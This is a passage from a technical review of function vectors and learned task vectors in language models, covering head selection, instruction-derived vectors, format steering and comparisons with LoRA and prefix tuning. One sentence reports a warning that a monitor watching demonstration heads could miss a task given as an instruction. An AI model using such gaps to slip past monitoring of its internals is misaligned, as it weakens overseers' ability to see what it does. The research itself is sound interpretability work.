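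Scores without the vector are near zero, as expected, because a sensible continuation of 'The word "daily", means' is a definition, not a French translation. The table therefore measures how often the vector overrides the sentence's natural continuation. This test is more lenient than the one on bare prompts, because the right word can come anywhere in the five tokens and the researchers added the vector again at every token the model generated. This may be why the past-tense vector, which recovered only 19.7% on bare prompts, did better in several of the sentences.

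With the English-French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then wrote the rest of the sentence in French, even though every demonstration used to create the vector was a single word. The vector seems to encode something like "write in French" as well as "translate this word".

### Giving each head its own weight

A function vector counts each selected head once and ignores all the others. In effect, it gives ten heads a weight of 1 and 438 heads a weight of 0. Saglam and colleagues let every head have its own weight $\omega(l,j)$ and compute a separate vector for each layer from the heads in that layer:

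$$v_t(l) = \sum_j \omega(l,j)\, \bar{a}^{\,t}(l,j)$$

They add each layer's vector at that layer. To find the weights, they run the model on shuffled-label prompts with these vectors added and use gradient descent to make the correct answer more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed, so training sets only 448 numbers per task for GPT-J. The head outputs still come from ordinary runs with demonstrations, so the method combines reading a vector from the model with training one.

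Averaged over their 15 tasks, the results were as follows.

| Vector added to GPT-J | Zero-shot | Shuffled-label, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 42% |
| Function vector | 24% | 53% |
| Hendel's hidden state | 26% | 53% |
| Learned head weights | 41% | 66% |

The learned weights gave the highest score in 29 of 30 comparisons. The zero-shot gain is more informative because training used only shuffled-label prompts. But the comparison changes several things at once: the new vectors go in at every layer, use all the heads, and have weights fitted to the correct answers of the task they are tested on. Spreading a function vector over its heads' own layers made little difference in the earlier experiment, so the fitting probably accounts for most of the gain. Fitting takes 10,000 samples and about 120,000 training steps per task, whereas a function vector for a new task takes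 100 prompts once the heads are known.

Saglam and colleagues found no pattern in the trained weights, so the weights don't show which heads matter. All of them lay between −3 and 3. They started as random draws from a standard normal distribution, and 448 such draws would cover about the same range without training. Many of the weights may therefore be leftover noise on heads that make no difference.

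*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) provides separate evidence that equal weights are a poor fit. Wang studied three small Pythia models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models saw four pairs of digits labelled A or B by a hidden rule and had to label a fifth. Of the heads that responded to the labels, some pushed towards the correct answer and others pushed against it. Setting the outputs of the opposing heads to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points across the six combinations of model and rule type. The largest gain took the smallest model from 54.6% to 61.4%. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, so these models could barely do the task to begin with.

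Wang chose the candidate heads by how directly their outputs favour one label over the other, not by their indirect effect. Ranking heads by average indirect effect would exclude a head that works against the right answer on most tasks, but not one that helps on most tasks and hurts on one. Heads of the second kind seem to exist, since one group opposed the correct answer on a digit rule but supported it on antonyms. If the ranking selected such heads, a function vector for the digit rule would include them at full strength.

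Saglam and colleagues also tested a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch to predict the values of mathematical functions. Shuffling the outputs makes no sense for such a model, because the shuffled data would fit no function it has learned. Instead, they made the prompts longer than any in training, which raises the model's error. Function vectors helped somewhat with linear functions. The learned weights, trained on prompts 25 to 37% longer than the original limit, kept the error low on even longer prompts too. However, the prompts in this test still contain correct demonstrations, so a vector could do well by correcting for the prompt's length without carrying the function itself.

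### Vectors from differences in activations

In-context vectors, which Liu and colleagues proposed shortly after function vectors, require no search for heads. To make them for antonyms, a researcher writes pairs of texts that differ only in whether they show the task, such as "Q: hot A: cold" and "Q: hot A: purple lamp". The researcher then runs the model on both texts in each pair, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and takes the main direction of the differences across all pairs, which gives one vector per layer. These vectors are multiplied by a chosen strength and added at every layer and every token, whereas a function vector is added at one layer and has no strength to set.

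*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon et al., 2024) compares function vectors with in-context vectors, mainly on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Four tasks needed an exact answer, which were antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalizing a word. Two called for a change of tone, making a toxic sentence harmless and following a negative review with positive text. Function vectors scored higher on all four exact tasks. On capitalization they reached 97.1%, against 66.5% for the in-context vector and 28.8% with neither. This is a strong result because the researchers tuned the strength and the number of demonstrations of the in-context vectors for each task but left the function vectors as they were.

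In-context vectors did better than function vectors on both tasks that called for a change of tone, and function vectors made the reviews less positive than no vector did. In one version of the test, 86.5% of continuations were positive with the in-context vector, 23.8% with no vector and 15.4% with the function vector. But the in-context vector also made the text much more repetitive, and the researchers had to leave the least fluent outputs ungraded. A different format for the text pairs made the text more fluent but the shift in tone weaker. The format also affected results on exact tasks. With another style of text pair, the in-context vector for capitalization scored 25.9%, slightly worse than no vector.

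It isn't settled whether in-context vectors or function vectors work better on exact tasks. In the 15-task comparison by Saglam and colleagues, in-context vectors averaged 31% on zero-shot prompts and beat function vectors on 14 tasks. Those 14 included antonyms and synonyms, on which Brumley and colleagues found the opposite. The two groups used different models and built their in-context vectors differently, and the capitalization result shows that how these vectors are built can decide the outcome.

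The layer where the function vector is added also affects performance. Moving it from a third of the way up the model to the middle improved average performance on the two tone tasks by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers improved it by up to 21%. The same changes lowered accuracy on the exact tasks. The function vectors may therefore have done poorly on tone partly because they were added at a layer that suits single words.

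Brumley and colleagues added up the indirect effects of the 20 strongest heads for each task and found that the total closely tracked how well the function vector worked. Both were high for capitals and low for making text harmless. They suggest that a few heads carry an exact task, while a change of tone depends on much more of the model. With six tasks, this is only tentative evidence. The measure may also explain part of the difference, because an indirect effect is a change in the probability of one correct token, and no single token makes a sentence polite.

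## Building the vector from a written instruction

All the function vectors discussed so far came from demonstrations. A written instruction is often easier to supply, and most current models can follow one. Davidson and colleagues adapted Todd's procedure to prompts that contain an instruction and a query, to build what they call an instruction function vector. Comparing this vector with the one from demonstrations also tests whether the two kinds of prompt lead to the same representation of a task.

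Most of the procedure stays the same, but one task can have many instructions, and an instruction has no labels to shuffle.

### Choosing the instructions

To generate instructions, Davidson and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 405B some demonstrations of a task and asked it to write ten prompts for a smaller model. They repeated this 20 times per task with a limit of ten words and 20 times with no limit, then removed duplicates. The instructions for country capitals ranged from "Map country names to their capitals" to "Identify the administrative center", which doesn't mention countries.

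For each model, task and length, they kept the five instructions with the highest accuracy on training data. They then averaged each head's output over 100 prompts, as in Todd's method, using 20 correctly answered prompts from each instruction. If a model didn't answer enough prompts correctly, they dropped the task for that model. The results therefore apply to well-chosen instructions, and a user's first attempt at wording a task might give a worse vector.

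### Finding a prompt that says nothing about the task

An uninformative baseline prompt is easy to make from demonstrations, because shuffling the outputs keeps the prompt's length, format and vocabulary the same. There is no equally clean way to make one from a written instruction. Scrambling the words of "Map a country to its capital city" would leave "country" and "capital" in the prompt, and those two words convey most of the task. Deleting the instruction would shorten the prompt and remove any sign that there was a task. A good baseline should resemble the instruction in every way except the task, but it isn't obvious what that means for a sentence.

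Davidson and colleagues used three baselines, all roughly matched to the instruction in length and in how probable the model finds the text.

| Baseline | How they made it | Example, in place of "Create an opposing term" |
|---|---|---|
| Equally probable tokens | Drew one token at a time, each about as probable as the token it replaced | "cabbage(path_info ===" |
| Real text | Took the opening words of a passage from Wikipedia | "Based in Toledo ," |
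| Another task's instruction | Took an instruction written for a different task | "Provide the plural version" |

As with demonstrations, the choice of baseline affects which heads score well. Another task's instruction still indicates that there is a task, so a head scores well by supplying the right one. When the baseline is random tokens or an encyclopedia sentence, a head may also score well by signalling that there is a task. Davidson and colleagues found that the top heads didn't differ much between baselines, although those for one baseline differed more from the other two.

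The replacement instructions in the third baseline sometimes fit the original task. One task is to find the word in a list that doesn't name an object, as in "envelope, cheerful, beef, net, stapler". Its replacement instructions included "Identify the word that doesn't fit", which also works for this task. Such overlap would make useful heads look weaker than they are, but averaging over the baselines reduces the error. Davidson and colleagues averaged each head's effect over the three baselines and two instruction lengths, then kept the top 20 heads in each model.

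### How much accuracy the vector recovers

Davidson and colleagues tested twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 50 datasets, nearly all from Todd's collection. They left out six classification tasks because the written instructions often didn't specify which labels to use. They added each vector a third of the way through the model's layers.

In the best models, the instruction function vector raised accuracy on zero-shot prompts from below 20% to above 50%. Without any vector, some of the models had these average scores across the tasks.

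| Model | Query alone | Query with a written instruction | Query with ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 15% | 71% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 11% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 13% | 77% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 8% | 85% | 85% |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 17% | 82% | 73% |
| OLMo 2 7B, post-trained | 15% | 84% | 77% |

The vector works, but writing the instruction in the prompt works much better and takes little computation, since most of the short instructions had 16 tokens or fewer. Unlike a vector that replaces ten demonstrations, one that replaces a short instruction saves very little computation, so instruction function vectors are more useful for studying models than for running them.

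Demonstration function vectors did better on shuffled-label prompts than instruction function vectors did on zero-shot prompts. Instruction function vectors did badly on shuffled-label prompts. Davidson and colleagues point out that part of this comes from the set-up. The method picks demonstration heads by how well they correct the model's answers on shuffled-label prompts, the same kind of prompt used to test them. It picks instruction heads on prompts that contain irrelevant text, but tests them on prompts without it.

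The fixed injection layer was also a poor choice for one model, the base Llama 3.1 8B. There, the instruction function vector had little effect at layer 11 of 32 and worked best at layer 15, while the demonstration function vector worked best at layer 8. Using the best layer for each model raised the scores but left the overall pattern unchanged.

### Adding both vectors at once

If the two vectors carried the same information, adding the second should give the model no new information. Davidson and colleagues focused on four Llama models, the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they added both vectors after the same layer, accuracy was higher than with either vector alone in every model except the base Llama 3.1 8B.

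But two vectors also push the hidden state further than one. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, and in some cases this did as well as adding the two different vectors, or better. This happened less often when they used the best layers, or tested each vector on the kind of prompt it didn't come from. So some of the gain from combining the vectors comes from a stronger push, but they leave open how much.

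Adding one vector twice isn't a perfect control either. If the two vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is $\alpha$, their sum has length

$$\lVert v_D + v_I \rVert = \sqrt{2 + 2\cos\alpha}$$

The sum of two equally long vectors at right angles is 1.41 times as long as either one, whereas doubling one vector makes it 2 times as long. The doubled vector might therefore perform better or worse than the sum because of its extra length. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length would separate the effect of strength from that of content.

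In an earlier study, *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) avoided the problem by averaging the vectors instead of adding them. They worked with models that take images as well as text, and used Hendel's method of replacing a whole hidden state. In one model, Idefics2, a vector from an instruction did about as well as one from five demonstrations, and the average of the two beat the five-demonstration vector by 18%. An average is never longer than the longer of the two vectors, so greater length can't explain the gain. It could arise because the two vectors carry different information, but it would also be expected if they were rough copies of one representation, because a vector from five demonstrations is noisy and averaging it with a second copy would reduce the noise.

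### Different heads, with some overlap

The more direct comparison is between the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations. The two lists shared 7 heads in each of the two Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in each of the two Llama 3.1 8B models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models mostly use different heads for the two kinds of prompt.

In both models, the overlap is still at least ten times what chance would produce. Llama 3.2 3B has 672 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share $20 \times 20 / 672 \approx 0.6$ heads on average. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so they would share about 0.4.

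The heads on both lists tend to be in later layers. Their average outputs for a task are also more similar between the two kinds of prompt in later layers than in earlier ones. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes heads that help a model recognise the task by attending to the labels in the demonstrations. An instruction has no labels, which may explain some of the differences elsewhere.

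Instructions also seem to depend on more heads, each with a smaller effect. In the four main Llama models, the mean indirect effect of the top 20 heads was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for demonstrations as for instructions. Among the top 100 heads in the two 3B models, the median effects were almost equal. A list of 20 heads therefore captures less of whatever handles instructions. When many heads have similar small effects, chance also has more influence on which ones are listed, which lowers the overlap. But the lists changed little between short and long instructions, so chance probably isn't the main explanation.

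### Swapping the heads

The heads can be chosen using one kind of prompt and their outputs averaged over another, so Davidson and colleagues built two mixed vectors. One used the instruction heads with outputs from runs with demonstrations, and the other used the demonstration heads with outputs from runs with instructions. Both did worse than the unmixed vectors, though the drop was usually smaller for the first, except in base models on shuffled-label prompts. A vector built from heads with almost no indirect effect did nothing, so the effect depends on which 20 heads are used.

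Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from demonstrations is more basic to these models. They argue that the heads that handle instructions also play a small part in handling demonstrations, while the demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. Their evidence is the average indirect effect of each list of heads on each kind of prompt, shown here in percentage points of probability.

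| Model | Demonstration heads on demonstrations | Instruction heads on demonstrations | Instruction heads on instructions | Demonstration heads on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

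In absolute terms, instruction heads help more with demonstrations (0.29 to 0.41) than demonstration heads help with instructions (0.10 to 0.27), but effects are larger on demonstrations. Relative to the effect of each format's own heads, demonstration heads help more with the other format. They have 28 to 50% of the effect that instruction heads have on instructions, while instruction heads have 16 to 25% of the effect that demonstration heads have on demonstrations.

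Davidson and colleagues reply to the worry about scale by noting that the median head in the whole model has a larger effect with instructions. This doesn't resolve the worry, because the comparison is between top heads, whose effects are larger with demonstrations. The mixed vectors have a similar problem, since the better mixture uses outputs from demonstrations, which may just carry a stronger signal. A better argument for their view is that base models give good function vectors from demonstrations but worse ones from instructions.

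### What post-training adds

The developers of OLMo 2, a family of open models, released a version after each stage of training, so Davidson and colleagues could see which stages improved the instruction function vector. The base model goes through supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), then direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse responses), and finally reinforcement learning. The first two stages each made the vector more accurate, and the last made little difference. Demonstration function vectors worked at every stage.

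With the instruction written in the prompt, the four versions scored 82%, 84%, 83% and 84%. The base model followed these instructions almost as well as the final one, but its vector was clearly worse, so post-training can't have improved the vector mainly by teaching the model to understand the instructions. It may have changed which heads carry the task to the last token, or how much of it they carry. In the base Llama models, for example, the heads that were only on the instruction list were several layers deeper on average than those only on the demonstration list. After post-training, the two groups were at about the same depth.

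*Weight Patching* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the change. It compares the attention per token that heads give to the instruction and to the rest of the prompt. In post-trained models with 8 and 13 billion weights, the heads that matter most for following instructions attended much more to the instruction. The difference was much smaller, close to zero, for the same heads in the base models and for random heads in the post-trained models. The paper concludes that the heads that matter most mainly read the rule and pass it on, and don't store the ability to carry it out.

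Base models can also use vectors they didn't produce. When Davidson and colleagues injected a post-trained model's instruction function vector into its base version, the base model's accuracy came close to the post-trained model's for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In the two smaller Llama 3.2 models, the vector had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy. In Hendel's terms, post-training would mostly improve $\mathcal{A}$, the part that produces the vector, because the base model's $f$ can already apply it.

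Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) come close to the opposite conclusion in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, a study of the same OLMo family. They saved the hidden state of the instruction's last token, usually a full stop, which the model reads before the query. They put this state into a prompt that had a filler token in place of the instruction, and measured how far the right answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

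The saved state did help, so the model had already summarised the instruction before it saw the query. A linear classifier could also identify from this state which of the tasks an instruction described, with over 98% accuracy, even when the wording varied. This was true of the base models too. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced which heads were active along the paths from the instruction to the answer, and concluded that a model needs post-training before the summary can select the right heads in later layers.

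Bigoulaeva and colleagues find that base models make the representation but can't use it properly, whereas the injection results suggest that base models can use a vector better than they can make one. Both findings may be right, because the studies look at different places. A function vector is added at the last token of the prompt, and by then the information has already moved there from the instruction. The path tracing also used only models with 1 billion weights, and the classifier may have picked up on words in the instruction that the model doesn't use.

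In the same study, replacing the state at two layers together improved the answer's rank by more than the sum of the two separate improvements. This held across all the models and tasks. One example was replacing layers 3 and 7 on the task of judging whether an animal can fly. If heads interact in the same way, indirect effects will understate their contribution.

### Picking heads by relevance

Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, changed both how to choose the heads for an instruction function vector and where to add their outputs. Their way of choosing heads goes as follows:

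1. Mark the words in each instruction that define the task, by deleting words until any further deletion would leave the task undefined.
2. Run the model on the instruction and a query.
3. Start from the score of the correct answer and divide it backwards, layer by layer, among the parts of the model that contributed to it. This is called layer-wise relevance propagation.
4. For each head, add up the relevance of its attention from the last token to the marked words, and keep the heads with the highest totals.

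If $J$ is the set of marked words and $R(A_h(j) \mid y)$ is the share of the correct answer's score that comes from head $h$ attending to word $j$, the head's total is

$$\rho_h = \sum_{j \in J} \max\big(R(A_h(j) \mid y),\, 0\big)$$

One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every head. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method processed 1,308 prompts per minute, compared with 1.6 using indirect effects. Averaged over three models, it was about 500 times as fast.

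Choosing heads by relevance was also more accurate on zero-shot prompts, beating selection by indirect effect in all three models by up to 19.4 percentage points. Much of the difference came from tasks such as capitalization and translation, where the indirect-effect heads barely worked. The advantage applies only to a single list of heads for all tasks. When Pham and colleagues chose separate heads for each task, the two methods did about equally well. Selection by indirect effect may produce a worse single list because it favors heads that help most tasks a little over heads that are essential to a few.

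Their other change was to add each head's average output at that head's own place in the model, which raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points and removed the need to choose a layer. Todd and colleagues saw no overall gain from the same change in GPT-J, but they used demonstrations, an older model and six tasks, any of which could explain the difference.

On antonyms, the combined method still got 41 answers wrong in Llama 3.2 3B, but 26 of these were synonyms of the expected word or prefixes such as "non" that could begin a correct answer. For example, the model gave "bad" as the opposite of "goodness", while the dataset's expected answer was "evil". Scoring only the first token against a single right answer therefore understates how well these vectors work.

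The method requires someone to mark the important words by hand, and Pham and colleagues dropped three tasks because the instructions didn't describe them properly. It also can't be applied unchanged to demonstrations, because they contain no words that define the task.

### One representation or several

Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and demonstrations don't produce a common task representation "through function vectors", but engage partly overlapping mechanisms. They acknowledge that their method's failure to find a common representation doesn't prove that none exists. Their tasks were also simple, their models had at most 8 billion weights, and they ran each setting only once.

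Pham and colleagues ranked heads for the same instructions by relevance and by indirect effect. The two lists were mostly different, but both gave working vectors. Different lists for instructions and demonstrations therefore don't prove that the representations differ. Davidson and colleagues used the same ranking method for both, so the low overlap they found isn't just a product of switching methods. But many heads may carry similar information, and a list of 20 would include only some of them.

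Choosing heads by their indirect effects may also miss the heads that would hold a common representation. According to *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), the heads with the largest causal effects barely overlap with those whose outputs stay the same when the task's format changes.

Luo and colleagues argue the opposite, that models map instructions and examples of a task to a shared task vector. Besides the result for averaged vectors, they showed that an instruction's vector can override a different task in the prompt. When the prompt contained one question about an image and the vector came from a second question, the model attempted the second question 36% of the time, compared with 9% when that question was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request). This shows that instruction vectors work, but it doesn't show that they match vectors from examples.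 The plot in which vectors group by task compares text examples with image examples and doesn't include instructions.

The two studies may not conflict, because they examined different things. Luo and colleagues used the whole hidden state, which sums the outputs of all the heads up to that layer. Different heads could process an instruction and a set of demonstrations and still leave the last token in a similar state. The similarity that Davidson and colleagues found in later layers is consistent with this. One could test it by building Hendel's vector once from instructions and once from demonstrations, in the models that Davidson and colleagues used, and measuring how similar the two vectors are.

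Davidson and colleagues warn that a monitor checking the demonstration heads for a task might miss the same task when a user states it as an instruction. This concern holds even if the two routes later converge.

### Steering towards a format or a length

Instructions often say how to answer instead of what to do, as in "respond in JSON" or "use at most three sentences". Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, made vectors for this kind of constraint without searching for heads. They ran the model on many requests with and without the constraint and averaged the difference between the hidden states at the last token. With $x_i^+$ for the state with the constraint and $x_i$ for the state without it, the direction is

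$$u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i^+ - x_i)$$

For formats, they set the strength separately for each hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h + c\,u, \qquad c = \bar{z} - h \cdot u$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average of $x_i^+ \cdot u$, which is how far the states with the constraint lie along the direction. If that average is 7, the method adds 5 to a new state at 2 and nothing to one already at 7. Unlike a function vector, the steering vector is added at every token, because models tend to drift away from an instruction as they write.

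Stolfo and colleagues tested this on four post-trained models with up to 9 billion weights. When the prompt didn't mention the format, the models followed it by accident about 10% of the time, for example by writing a sentence without commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, the models already complied 60 to 90% of the time, and steering notably improved compliance in two of the four. As with function vectors, the written instruction was far more effective than the vector alone.

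The vectors may also contain more than the constraint. When Stolfo and colleagues passed them through the unembedding, the vector for answering in JSON raised the scores of "json" and opening brackets. But the vector for answering in Urdu raised "Islam" and "Pakistan", which are topics associated with the language rather than Urdu words. Steering with such a vector could change the subject of an answer as well as its language.

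If the instruction is in the prompt anyway, another option is to make the model attend to it more. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three ways to do this. PASTA reduces attention to everything except the instruction in a few selected heads. SpotLight adjusts all heads so that the instruction gets at least a set share of attention, and InstABoost adds a fixed amount to the instruction's attention scores in every head. SpotLight and InstABoost need neither a vector nor a search for heads, but all three methods still need the instruction in the prompt.

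## Training a vector, a prompt or a few weights

The task vectors described so far all came from runs in which the prompt conveyed the task. Saglam and colleagues trained a weight for each head, but they applied those weights to head outputs from runs with demonstrations. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) train the vector itself, using only queries and their correct answers. This learned task vector is an alternative to older methods that also train a small addition to a model, such as prompt tuning, prefix tuning and LoRA.

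### Finding the vector by gradient descent

For the country-capital task, training goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a bare query, "Egypt Answer:", and add a vector $\theta$ to the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer.
2. Take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "Cairo". This is the error. A probability of 0.20 gives an error of 1.61, and a probability of 0.90 gives 0.11.
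3. Compute how the error would change with each of the 4,096 entries of $\theta$, and shift $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers it. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat with other countries. Stop when accuracy on a separate set of countries hasn't improved for two rounds, and keep the best vector.

In symbols, training minimises

$$-\log p(y \mid x,\, \theta,\, \mathbb{L},\, \mathbb{P})$$

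where $x$ is the query, $y$ is its correct answer, $\mathbb{L}$ is the set of layers and $\mathbb{P}$ is the set of token positions that receive a vector. Each combination of layer and position gets its own vector, so five positions at eight layers make 40 vectors. A round uses up to 100 examples and training lasts at most ten rounds. At the 0.049 seconds per example that Yang and colleagues measured on Llama 3.1 8B, this takes under a minute, not counting the checks between rounds.

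Training needs far more labelled data than a prompt does. For antonyms, Yang and colleagues used 240 pairs to train the vector and 160 to decide when to stop, compared with the eight pairs in an eight-demonstration prompt. Extraction needs only ordinary runs of the model, but training also needs gradients, which take up memory. On Llama 3.1 8B, peak memory was 43.6 GB during training and 16.4 GB when the finished vector was used.

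In exchange, the quality of a learned vector doesn't depend on how well the model represents the demonstrations or which heads a researcher selects.

Extracted and learned vectors also provide different evidence about the model. An extracted vector comes from a run with demonstrations, so it is evidence about what the model computes from them. A learned vector that works shows only that the later layers can turn some vector into correct answers, and the model may never produce such a vector by itself.

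### How accurate learned vectors are

Yang and colleagues tested seven tasks. Three came from Todd's collection: country capitals, antonyms and capitalizing a word's first letter. The other four were classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the type of answer a question calls for (TREC), and whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and RTE). On Llama 3.1 8B, a learned vector added at the middle layer averaged 83.5%, compared with slightly under 80% for eight demonstrations. Hendel's hidden state scored 37.8% at the same layer, and a function vector scored 37.3%.

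The middle layer was a poor choice for function vectors, which Todd and colleagues usually added about a third of the way through the model. Yang and colleagues also summed the outputs of 100 heads in every model, while Todd and colleagues used 20 for Llama 2 7B. But the learned vector beat both extracted ones at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gap.

The results for three larger models are less uniform.

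| Model | Query alone | Eight demonstrations | Learned vector, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 34B | 14.8% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.5% | 81.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.5% | 85.4% | 75.6% |

In Qwen2.5 32B, accuracy was almost ten points lower with the vector than with the demonstrations. Training a separate vector for each of the last five tokens raised accuracy to 87.2%, so the single vector seems to have been too small an addition at that layer.

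Another test required answers longer than one word. The questions offered a small reward now or a larger one later, such as one donut now or two in an hour, and the vector had to make the model choose the immediate reward. Another language model graded the written answers, giving 10 points for the immediate choice and 0 for anything else. The learned vector scored higher than both extracted vectors and the prompt with demonstrations. Because the task is still a choice between two options, the result is weak evidence about tasks where the content of a long answer matters.

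### Prompt tuning, prefix tuning and LoRA

All three older methods keep the model's original weights fixed and train a small addition by gradient descent, but they put the addition in different places.

Prompt tuning adds virtual tokens to the prompt and trains their input vectors directly. These tokens don't correspond to words. In a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, twenty virtual tokens require training 81,920 numbers. The model has to process the virtual tokens with every query, like any other tokens.

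Prefix tuning trains additional keys and values for the attention heads and places them before the real ones. A token's key and value are vectors computed from its hidden state. A head compares the current token with an earlier token's key to determine how much attention to give the earlier token, then copies from that token's value. The heads can attend to the trained keys and values as if more text had come earlier, but the model doesn't process any extra tokens.

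LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes what a weight matrix does. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, LoRA adds a second, trained product:

$$h' = Wx + BAx$$

Here $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, is small, which keeps the number of trained values low. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 1 means training 8,192 values instead of 16.8 million. Adding $BA$ to $W$ in advance removes LoRA's extra computation, but the model is then set up for that one task until someone subtracts $BA$.

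Within one layer, adding a virtual token or key shrinks a head's attention to all the original tokens by the same factor, so it can't change the ratios between them. For example, if a head gives 60% of its attention to "Egypt" and 40% to the arrow, and a virtual token then takes half of the attention, the shares become 30% and 20%, still a ratio of three to two. Adding a vector to the hidden state of "Egypt" can change the ratio, because it changes that token's own key. A virtual token can still change the ratio in later layers, because it also changes the head's output, and the next layer computes its keys from the changed hidden states.

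### Comparing them at the same size

Yang and colleagues compared a learned vector with prefix tuning and LoRA on SST-2, the film-review task. They applied all three only at the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B. To shrink both older methods to roughly the size of a vector, they limited prefix tuning to two extra positions and LoRA to rank 1 on a single matrix.

| Method | Trained numbers | Accuracy | Seconds per example, training | Seconds per query, in use |
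|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 4,096 | 85.67% | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| LoRA | 8,192 | 91.63% | 0.053 | 0.032 |
| Learned task vector | 4,096 | 92.89% | 0.049 | 0.024 |

The three accuracies match 747, 799 and 810 correct answers out of 872, the size of the SST-2 validation set. The learned vector therefore classified 11 more sentences correctly than LoRA. Each score has a standard error of about one point, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so the two methods are roughly tied. The vector's seven-point lead over prefix tuning is harder to attribute to chance.

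The differences in speed are small too, and merging LoRA's matrices into the weights would remove its extra 0.008 seconds per query. Memory use was nearly identical. People normally use LoRA at many layers and with higher ranks, so the comparison is also weak evidence about LoRA in normal use. It does show that 4,096 numbers are enough to do well on an easy classification task.

### Late layers, other tokens and prompts with demonstrations

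Hendel's and Todd's vectors work at the last token and in the early or middle layers, and do little elsewhere. Yang and colleagues trained vectors for other tokens and layers to find out whether the extracted vectors fail there because they are unsuitable or because the later layers can't use a vector inserted there. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Where the vector goes | Hendel's hidden state | Function vector | Learned vector |
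|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 of 32 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |
| Last token, layer 16, after eight demonstrations | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

The clearest case is the fourth token, where extracted vectors almost never work. This agrees with Li, Campbell and colleagues' finding that the last token is nearly the only useful source. A learned vector loses only five points at the fourth token, because later tokens can attend to it and carry its information to the end of the prompt. So the model can pick up a task from an early token, but an ordinary run doesn't leave a usable vector there. The loss varies between models. In Qwen2.5 32B, the learned vector scored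 75.6% at the last token and 36.0% at the fourth.

Extracted vectors made the model worse when the prompt already included demonstrations. Learned vectors, trained this time on prompts with demonstrations, raised its accuracy from just under 80% to 84.6%. The learned vector had reached only one point less from the query alone, so the eight demonstrations added almost nothing once a vector was in place.

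Adding vectors at many tokens and layers at once did worse than adding one. Yang and colleagues found that the drop came from the country capitals, capitalization and antonym tasks, and suggest overfitting as the cause. That is plausible for country capitals, where the training set had only 120 countries while 40 vectors contain about 164,000 numbers.

Learned vectors also lose accuracy when added at deeper layers, but more gradually than extracted ones, and they still have a clear effect in late layers. Yang and colleagues say this challenges the idea that a vector stops working beyond some critical depth. However, their tasks mostly have one-token answers, and a limit on depth remains for longer ones. A vector added to the prompt after the final layer can influence the first token of the answer but none of the later ones, because there are no attention heads left to pass it on.

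### Which heads pass the vector on

A vector added at layer 16 has to affect the answer through the layers above it. Each attention head multiplies the hidden states it reads by its value matrix $W_V$ and its output matrix $W_O$. If $c_j$ is the share of its attention that goes to token $j$, the head's output at the last token is

$$a = \sum_{j} c_j\, W_O W_V h_j$$

If we leave out a normalization step and any change that $\theta$ makes to the attention shares, adding $\theta$ to the hidden state of the last token, number $N$, adds $c_N W_O W_V \theta$ to the head's output. A head that puts 30% of its attention on the last token therefore passes on the transformed vector $W_O W_V \theta$ at 30% strength, and a head that puts no attention there doesn't pass it on.

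To test whether this is the main route, Yang and colleagues computed $W_O W_V \theta$ for every head in the later layers and added up the results. They rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$ and injected it in place of $\theta$. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reconstructed vector restored much of the accuracy gain. A vector built in the same way from the feed-forward blocks restored far less, and combining it with the heads' vector did not improve accuracy further.

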